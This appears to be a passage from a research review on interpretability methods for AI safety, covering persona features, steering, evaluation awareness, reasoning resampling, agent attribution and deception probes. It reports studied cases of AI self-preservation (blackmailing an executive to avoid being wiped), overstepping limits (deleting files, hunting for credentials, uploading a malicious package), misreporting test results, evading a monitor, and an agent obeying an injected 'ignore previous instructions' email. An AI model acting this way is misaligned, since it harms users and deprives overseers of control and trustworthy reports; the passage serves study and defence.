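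The misconduct could take many forms, so the researchers measured it as a rate. They gave the model 44 prompts and had GPT-4o grade the replies for malicious intent or for promoting illegal or unethical acts. They then looked for the features responsible:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They compared each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 that had risen.
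3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of replies incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which the ten fired most strongly.

The strongest of the ten, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a persona. Several others fire on sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

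The kind of misconduct depended on the feature, which a single misalignment score would not show. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features produced factual errors.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and lowered those of misaligned models to nearly their original rates. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

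Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from such text, and that training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. This is plausible, but it does not explain how the feature turns a question about money into a plan to rob a bank. They say that explaining this may require work on circuits.

The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The misalignment score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

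Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misconduct to look for, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief. In a partial test of a harder case, they ranked features by how much their activation had risen on the training data, without using the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But the steering step requires counting instances of the behaviour, which a researcher could not do without knowing what the behaviour was.

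Brief fine-tuning on a narrow topic can also leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms, some of them emergently misaligned, with their original versions. The average difference in activations on just the first five tokens of unrelated web text carried information about the training topic. An AI agent with access to this difference was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Methods that work on model organisms may therefore work less well on a model that acquired an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training.

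### Emotion vectors and destructive commands

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic applied internal directions to an agent's actions. Following its earlier research on emotion concepts, Anthropic built emotion vectors from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. It also used persona vectors and features from a sparse autoencoder.

The behaviour was taking destructive steps without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete or changing a live database when asked only to diagnose a problem. The researchers took real examples from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent and cut each transcript just before the destructive command. They then had an earlier version of the model continue each transcript, with and without steering, and measured how often it took a destructive step.

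Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Anthropic found the emotional effects somewhat unexpected and suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think.

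The researchers then compared unsteered transcripts. In the steps before a destructive command, the positive emotion vectors were more active, and the negative and cautious ones less active, than in similar transcripts where the model paused to think. This pattern matches the steering results, which makes it more likely that the vectors play some part in the behaviour even without steering.

Steering can also reduce a behaviour whether a feature is strengthened or weakened. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening this feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced credential searches, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the risky act and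 a negative judgment of it. Someone who tried only strengthening the feature might have concluded that it prevents credential searches.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a larger set of experiments that includes the one in which steering made the model misbehave more often. The main test had 100 prompts that each put the model in an invented situation where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it remarked on being tested.

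Anthropic tried 14 directions. Four each came from a pair of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The other ten were features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Weakening any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The most effective raised misconduct to 8 or 9%, but most raised it to no more than 5% or left it at zero.

The researchers also weakened ten random features by the same amount as the chosen ones. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misconduct, so disturbing the model is unlikely to explain the whole result.

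The steered model may still have been impaired. In one scenario, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's earlier misconduct. The unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files, while the steered model deleted them along with its routine work. When Claude misbehaves in such scenarios without steering, it usually reasons about the misbehaviour in writing, but the steered model did not. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning or made it take every available action without considering the ethics.

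The effect also depended on the test. With 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised misconduct from zero to one or a few cases. In a test involving financial crimes, misconduct stayed at zero. Even in the main test, the steered model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.

Anthropic points out that the results do not imply that the model is deliberately trying to deceive testers. Recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

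### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Steering shows what happens when researchers change a direction, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction without steering. Anthropic tested this for four of its evaluation-awareness features on 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only a little better than chance. They may explain a small part of the ordinary variation in the model's conduct.

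Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in open-weight models. They rebuilt a direction that Hua and colleagues derived in 2025 from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might say that the model is talking to a real user, and the other to an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, the direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions fairly well in at least one layer. But it hardly predicted which replies would mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every layer and was mostly no better than for random directions.

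Steering four of these models towards the evaluation side of the direction still made them mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction could therefore influence what the models wrote, even though its natural variation was only weakly related to what they wrote.

At least 93.9% of each model's unsteered replies scored 0, so Heidari and colleagues had few positive cases to predict, and a weak correlation is not surprising. Their direction may also respond to style, because the real conversations came from one dataset and the test questions from others, and benchmark questions read differently from ordinary requests.

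Steering can also produce a behaviour through unusual activations. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares steering a model towards a persona with prompting it to adopt one. The two methods produced quite different activations, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.20 at the layers most relevant to safety.

There is a mathematical reason why successful steering cannot identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider steering weak enough for the logits to respond in a straight line:

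change in logits ≈ steering strength × J × v

Here v is the steering vector, and J is the matrix of rates at which each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If a vector u has no effect on the logits, so that J × u = 0, then v + u has the same effect as v. The same is true for any multiple of u, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour. They might include the one the model uses, but we cannot tell from the replies which it is.

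Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits in two small models. For each trait they made one vector by subtraction and another from the direction in which activations varied most. The two vectors for each trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with either gave trait scores that differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so these comparisons are less decisive than the mathematical argument.

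Researchers can narrow the possibilities with evidence that does not come from steering. In unsteered transcripts, some emotion vectors were more active before destructive commands and others were less active. The graphs of the hidden-goal model showed specific connections from the chat format to the bias features, and from there to "And". Even with such evidence, a direction identifies only a tendency. A sycophancy vector might reliably increase or decrease the flattery in the business-plan reply without showing which details of the user's message activated it, or how it led the model to leave out a warning.

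### When this is enough for an audit

An auditor may not need to know how a model recognises tests. The rate of misconduct under steering is still useful for judging whether the model would behave worse when it does not suspect a test. Steering must change what the model treats as real, and steering along random directions must not change its conduct, but more than one direction may work. Nanda argues that simple difference vectors and probes work better than sparse autoencoders when researchers already know which concept they want.

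Features can also help people choose which transcripts to read. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts where a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out uninteresting ones, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one case, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched its files for the criteria that would determine its score. The feature doesn't have to cause the behaviour, or even track it very accurately, because a false alarm just takes some time to read.

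When researchers find no problem, the result is harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues would treat it as only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

Audits now use internal evidence to judge what a model recognises as well as what it does. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe activations in words. These descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated conversations designed to test its conduct, mostly when the text didn't mention it. They showed such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns sampled from real coding sessions. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details, and the results of a probe made by subtraction matched them only weakly. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only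 modest effects on behaviour so far. The card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that when the model takes reckless actions, internal analyses indicate that it is aware the actions are transgressive.

Such evidence is weakest for establishing what a model believed on a particular occasion. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Analyses of the model's internals suggested that some of these statements conflicted with its internal state or were more confident than that state warranted, but Anthropic rated this evidence as weak. It relied more on reading the model's reasoning and on rerunning the model from chosen points with altered evidence.

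## Finding the sentences that matter in long reasoning

Anthropic investigated the package upload partly by rerunning the model from chosen points in its reasoning. The same approach can show which sentences led a model to an answer or an action. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they respond. Policy-gradient attribution gives all those tokens the same score, and a circuit analysis usually explains only one of them. A sentence is a convenient intermediate unit because it tends to state a single step and researchers can replace it without looking inside the model.

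### Resampling from a sentence

In a method called resampling, researchers cut the reasoning off just after a sentence and have the model write many continuations. They then cut it off just before that sentence and have the model write the same number, so that something else takes the sentence's place, and compare how the two sets end.

Suppose the coding agent with the failed tests writes "A failure would end the project." It falsely reports success in 60 of 100 continuations that keep this sentence and in 35 of 100 that replace it. The sentence raises the rate of false reports by an estimated 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so the true effect is probably between 12 and 38 points.

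When there are more than two possible outcomes, researchers use the KL divergence between the two distributions. In this example it is

0.35 × log(0.35 / 0.60) + 0.65 × log(0.65 / 0.40) = 0.13

As before, the divergence does not show the direction of the change.

The replacement may also say much the same thing as the original sentence. If 40% of replacements did, and their continuations still ended in a false report 60% of the time, the rate without the sentence would appear to be 45% instead of 35%. Researchers therefore compare the sentences' embeddings and discard replacements that are too similar to the original.

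In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to ten hard mathematics problems that a 14B reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 25 to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so drawing 100 continuations at every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per solution.

Earlier work measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer, and found that calculations mattered most. With resampling, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. These plans are written out in the reasoning, unlike the "rabbit" plan. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but it usually follows once the model has decided to do it.

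In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Accuracy across continuations fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

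### Links between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs that a sentence matters. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state plans, express doubt or check work. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more effect on later sentences under resampling, but the correlation was only 0.22, and a sentence's position in the text also affects how much attention it gets.

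A more direct test blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the model's predictions for each later sentence change. In the base-16 problem, this linked the doubtful "20 bits" to the point where the model wrote that it conflicted with 19, and then to the model's explanation of the mistake. Across all pairs of sentences, the results had a correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state it would not normally be in.

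*ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the analysis of links on two 32B models and compared the links with annotations of which steps depend on which. The links predicted these dependencies no better than choosing the most recent steps. A manual check of 30 high-scoring links missing from the annotations suggested that annotation errors were not the reason. A sentence can affect the wording of a later one without being a premise for it, so causal links between sentences do not necessarily show the structure of the argument.

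*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits linear equations that describe how the log-probability of each part of the reasoning depends on earlier parts. On five datasets and four models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. The method explains only the text the model wrote, while resampling also shows where the reasoning might have gone.

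### Reasons given for blackmail

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to study a harmful decision. In their scenario, an AI email assistant reads that its company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive responsible, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. From each of four models, the researchers took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and drew 100 continuations per sentence. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

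Models often repeat an idea after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many rounds of resampling it took until an idea stopped reappearing, and measured outcomes only in continuations where it never returned. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For two outcomes near 50%, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formulated a plan had a larger effect.

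The measure itself may partly produce the result for plans. A continuation in which the plan to threaten Kyle never returns is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so keeping only those continuations also selects for harmless outcomes. The same selection would, if anything, exaggerate the effect of sentences about self-preservation, which makes their low score more convincing. But the researchers looked only at text. A model could still represent its own survival internally even if the sentences about it make little difference.

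### Why handwritten sentences have less effect

Another way to test a sentence is to insert it and see whether the decision changes. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives to blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs, changed the blackmail rate very little on average. The researchers also sampled many sentences from the model at the insertion point and selected some for their meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

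According to the researchers, the model ignores or corrects text from elsewhere because such text fits poorly with what precedes it. After a remark about Kyle's passcode, they inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model went on discussing his keycard. In another run, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have the passcode, then wrote "However, that's speculative" and considered emailing the board instead. Besides being the model's own, the second sentence objects to a particular idea, so it may have redirected the model partly because it was more relevant.

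In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11% of the resampled sentences and 25 to 28% of the others. Even when an AI agent used token probabilities to write more likely insertions, they still affected blackmail less than resampled sentences did. In mathematics, however, the model ignored 32% of resampled sentences and only 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Handwritten edits therefore seem most likely to understate the importance of reasoning in decisions like whether to blackmail Kyle.

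### Hints without a pivot

The most important result for circuit analysis is about influences that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

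They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. At each length they drew 100 continuations and counted how many ended in the hinted answer. This is like activation patching with text in place of activations, because it carries over only the part of the hint's influence that is contained in the copied sentences.

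The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues (2026) added sentences. In their slides for the ICLR conference, they say there is "no single pivot point". Each sentence was plausible enough that the model did not immediately retract it once the hint was removed, but together the sentences led towards the wrong answer. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

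A search for one decisive token could therefore fail even with perfect tools. An attribution graph for the final "B" might lead back to the last few sentences, which already favour (B). A graph for an earlier word would explain only a small part of the bias. The missing "Wait" is a partial target, because researchers could compare its logit at the same point in the same text with and without the hint. But they would have to do this at many points, and the hint also influences which facts the model recalls and how it presents them.

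Small effects are also hard to measure. Suppose a hint raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 70% over 25 sentences, an average of 2 points per sentence. With 100 continuations at each point, the standard error of each sentence's estimated effect is about 7 points. The overall rise would be obvious, but any ranking of the sentences would be mostly noise. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 5,000 continuations at each point.

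Pooling similar sentences from many reasoning texts is a solution that takes less compute. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B deciding whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They used eight résumés and changed only the names, to suggest different ethnicities and genders. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 reasoning texts and drew just one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects.

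Most effects were a few percentage points. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 points. For another, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Such a sentence would be easy to target with circuit analysis, but the analysis would explain very little about the refusal.

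Changing the name changed how often the model wrote some of these sentences. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black female and White male names. The regression cannot prove that the sentences caused the gap, but its result is consistent with a bias that works through many ordinary remarks.

### A hint traced to one number

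A hint can also act at a single point. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The attribution graph for this invented number led back to the "4" in the hint and the 5 that the model would multiply by next. Features for dividing by 5 combined the two to produce 0.8. The researchers call this motivated reasoning because the model worked backwards from the suggested answer. Suppressing the features in this path made the model less likely to write 0.8, and changing the suggested answer changed the invented number to match. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64 instead, it correctly took the square root of 64 to be 8, whatever answer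 the user suggested.

Several things made this case manageable. The hint and the next step together allowed only one intermediate number, and the model wrote that number in a few tokens. The model did no real calculation of the cosine that could also have influenced the number. The researchers also suspected what had happened, so they knew to trace the intermediate number. If they had traced the final 4, the graph would probably have shown the model correctly multiplying 0.8 by 5.

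A professor's opinion that the answer is (B) does not imply any particular intermediate step, because the model can support (B) by recalling one fact, omitting another or stopping before it checks its work. The graph for the cosine also cannot explain why the model attended to the hint.

### Tracing an agent's action to earlier events

An agent's action may depend on an email, a stored memory or a tool's output as well as on its own reasoning. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the events responsible by replaying the agent's log one event at a time. After each event, they record the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took:

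gain from event i = log p(action | events 1 to i) − log p(action | events 1 to i − 1)

If the action's log-probability is −60 before the agent opens an email and −20 afterwards, the email gets a gain of 40. The method then ranks the sentences within a high-scoring event by how much the action's log-probability falls without each sentence and how high it is given that sentence alone.

In one test, a user asked an agent to read an email, and the agent sent private address data to a stranger. The method singled out the email, and within it the instruction to ignore previous instructions. In another test, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped earn $800.

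The tests covered only eight logs, all from Llama-3.1-70B. In 94% of cases, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had chosen. The annotators were judging which sentences probably mattered, so this figure measures agreement with sensible readers, who might miss an influence that is not apparent from the text.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 1,351 logs of up to 97 events. Each log is labelled with the main cause of the agent's action. The paper compares the replay method with leave-one-out, which removes one event from the full log and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

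| What the agent did | Replay | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Took an unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refused for safety reasons | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All actions | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The two methods can miss different events. Replay can miss an event that matters only in combination with a later one, because the first event alone doesn't make the action more likely. Leave-one-out can miss an event whose information also appears elsewhere in the log. For example, removing the user's request may change little once the agent's own steps show what it was asked to do.

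Distant causes were harder to find. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labelled cause 85% of the time when it came immediately before the action and 37% of the time when it came earlier. Some of these misses may be due to the labels, which AI models helped produce and which may not be the only reasonable explanations.

The benchmark also labels intermediate events in some unsafe logs. Leave-one-out ranked 64 to 90% of the steps that carried out the unsafe action in its top three, but only 21 to 29% of the earlier steps through which an attacker's influence spread. For the agent that copies the customer database on Friday, Monday's permission request is more like those earlier steps. Both methods also score only the exact action in the log, so they do not show whether the agent would otherwise have done something equally harmful.

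### From a sentence to a circuit

Resampling could give a circuit analysis a place to start. In the base-16 problem, a researcher could collect the alternatives to sentence 13, find the first token at which the successful continuations differ from the others, and subtract one competing token's logit from the other's, as with "Mary" and "John". A circuit analysis of that difference would explain why the model converted the number, a step that resampling has already shown to affect the answer.

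*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) does something similar for logic puzzles, but identifies the important tokens as those the model predicts with the least certainty. Most of these tokens determine which premise to use, whether to add another, or which rule to apply. For each decision, patching about 3% of the attention heads at that point restored most of the original behaviour. The researchers could create contrast pairs of equal length, with each decision at a known position, because the puzzles use a fixed notation, which ordinary reasoning about whether to blackmail someone lacks.

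Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closest to joining the two levels in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. In each sentence, they find tokens the model was unsure of, replace them one at a time, and have the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. They keep the tokens whose replacement most changes the sentence and the model's next predictions, and trace a small circuit from the last of them. Another network compresses each circuit into a list of numbers, which they compare with the model's representation of the written sentences. A large mismatch suggests the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

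This method detected unfaithful reasoning better than existing methods on four datasets. But it outputs a score, and compressing the circuits makes it hard to see what the model did instead. The replacements also test only local effects, so a token can rank highly without changing the final answer.

Resampling has identified sentences that matter in decisions such as blackmail, but no published study appears to have traced the circuit that produced one. One obstacle is length, because Lindsey and colleagues limited their prompts to about a hundred tokens, and the emails alone in the blackmail scenario are far longer.

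## Strategic deception and the problem of labelling it

If researchers traced the coding agent's false report of passing tests to one sentence in its reasoning, and from there to a circuit, they would know how the agent came to write the report. They would still need a reason to call it deception instead of a mistake. Researchers looking for deception inside a model have to start from examples labelled as deceptive or honest, and wrong labels can lead them to the wrong circuit, feature or probe.

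### False statements, lies and deception

A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts. Researchers who work on lie detection usually call it a lie if the model believes it to be false. Strategic deception also needs a purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. The coding agent could produce several combinations of the three:

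| What the agent does | False statement? | Lie? | Strategic deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the log and reports that the tests passed | Yes | No | No |
| Writes "all tests passed" after every task, out of a habit from training | Yes, if they failed | Unclear | No |
| Knows that the tests failed and reports success to keep the project alive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the failing tests and reports that all remaining tests pass, to keep the project alive | No | No | Yes |

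A reader with the report and the log can fill in only the first of the three columns. Under this definition, a true report can still be a lie. If the agent misread a log of passing tests as a failure and then reported success, it would be lying.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for different reasons. It may have no information about the supplement and be completing the sentence the way such sentences usually go. It may have seen evidence against the supplement but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have the objective of keeping the user engaged and predict that a pleasing answer will do that. To call the sentence strategic, Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that the model has an objective,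 represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and chose the sentence for that reason.

They also surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception. All of them test whether a model states falsehoods, but only nine test whether it leaves out something important, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. An agent that deletes the failing tests would therefore do well on most of these benchmarks.

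### Beliefs, aims and roles

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

To show how hard it is to establish the goal behind a behaviour, they describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. They raise the same question about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It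 may have been hiding its bias, or it may only have learned to use harsher words for some people.

A prompt can change a model's beliefs, which makes lies hard to label. A common way to establish a lie is to ask the model a question neutrally, ask again under pressure, and compare the answers. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, and then found it very hard to make the model admit to being Gemini. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. Telling the model to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect.

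The model may also be playing a role, much as a novelist can write a character who lies without lying to the reader. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether the documents in the agent's care are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, although it reads more like fiction.

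Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Written reasoning can reveal an intention to deceive, but if researchers rely on it for labels, they will label as honest any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief, but they then have to check that it does. Agents offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. If a coding agent edits a failing test and then reports that nothing failed, the edit is some evidence that it knew about the failure.

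### Features for keeping a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for a circuit for deception in Qwen3-4B. They wrote 100 prompts that gave the model a secret word, such as a random string of letters and digits, and said that it had to stay hidden. The user then asked for the word. If the model revealed it, they counted the reply as non-deceptive, and otherwise as deceptive. They found features for this behaviour in four steps:

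1. They drew an attribution graph for a prompt.
2. They picked out words in it such as "hidden", "private" and "confidential".
3. They followed the connections from these words to the output and noted every feature whose label had to do with negation, concealment or secrecy.
4. They steered the noted features and kept those that switched the reply from withholding the word to revealing it, or the reverse.

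This gave 112 features. The ten most common each appeared in 55 to 95% of the prompts. When Lim and colleagues suppressed these ten together, the model revealed the word in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it. Two features, for secrets and for obscuring information, had the most connections to the others. Suppressing just these two also made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it, while suppressing other pairs from the top ten did so in an average of 45.8% of cases.

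It is doubtful that this behaviour is deception. Lim and colleagues define deception as intentionally withholding information because of explicit instructions. That definition would include a bank's chatbot that refuses to read out a password. A model that replies "I can't share that" doesn't give the user a false belief. To deceive the user, it would have to give a wrong word or deny that there was a word, and the scoring doesn't separate those replies from an open refusal.

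The main result, that features about secrecy can switch the reply, is also less surprising because they chose features that had labels about secrecy and could switch the reply. The prompts include a sentence saying that the word must stay hidden, so these features may represent that instruction. Suppressing them could have the same effect as deleting the sentence, after which the model would simply answer the question.

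Strengthening the top ten features also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it, which fits poorly with the idea that these features produce deception. The steering was strong enough to disrupt the model in other ways. Lim and colleagues added or subtracted five times a feature's activation, so a suppressed feature ended at minus four times its original value instead of at zero.

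The control groups came from the same list of 112 secrecy features, so the comparison shows that some of these features matter more than others, but not what happens when researchers disturb unrelated features this much. It also favours features that are active on many prompts, because multiplying an activation of zero changes nothing. It would be more informative to test whether the same features affect a lie that no prompt has asked for.

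### A game in which 38 models lied

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, came closer to such a test, with discouraging results. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. Each model received a made-up record of the first rounds that cast it as the hidden leader of the Fascists, with the other players demanding to know its team. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and all 38 models lied at least once.

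DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined features in Gemma and Llama models whose automatic labels mentioned deception. In Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. The only one that activated reliably was labelled as secrecy in interactions, which is close to what Lim and colleagues found. In Llama 3.3 70B, they could stop the model from mentioning bananas by turning down a feature for bananas, but they tried more than 100 features related to deception, and turning them down did not stop the model from lying about its team.

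A language model writes each automatic label from the texts on which a feature fires. A feature that fires on news stories about fraud will get a label about deception, but it may not fire when the model being studied outputs something false. The failure of these features to fire when that model lies is therefore better evidence against the labels than against the existence of some mechanism for lying.

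The study is also small, with two to 30 trials per model, and its lies are bluffs in a game where players expect bluffing. If the models treated the game as fiction, perhaps even a perfect detector of strategic deception should not have flagged them.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave Llama 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Feature activations, without any labels, separated replies that made the trade from replies that refused. This doesn't show that the features detect deception, because a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", so they may only show that one group of replies contained an order to buy shares.

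### Probes for an intention to deceive

A probe depends on its training examples rather than on feature labels. The most widely tested probe for strategic deception comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model reads an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same partial reply, such as "The blue whale is the". The researchers leave out the reply's last five tokens so that it stops before it becomes true or false. They then train a classifier to tell from the residual stream which instruction the model read.

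The usual measure of such probes is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

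In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the second figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, but the code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens. With the threshold set from whole-reply scores, the probe caught 73.2%.

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma-2-9B with ten sets of examples. The AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts, where the model lies under pressure. Earlier work had found that such probes also produce false positives on fiction and role-play.

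Changing the pair of instructions affected the scores far more than changing the layer or the facts. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. The best single pair averaged 0.721 across the sets, and choosing the best pair for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on examples from the test set itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained something that separated the two groups in nearly every set, but it differed between sets, and some of it may have been unrelated to deception.

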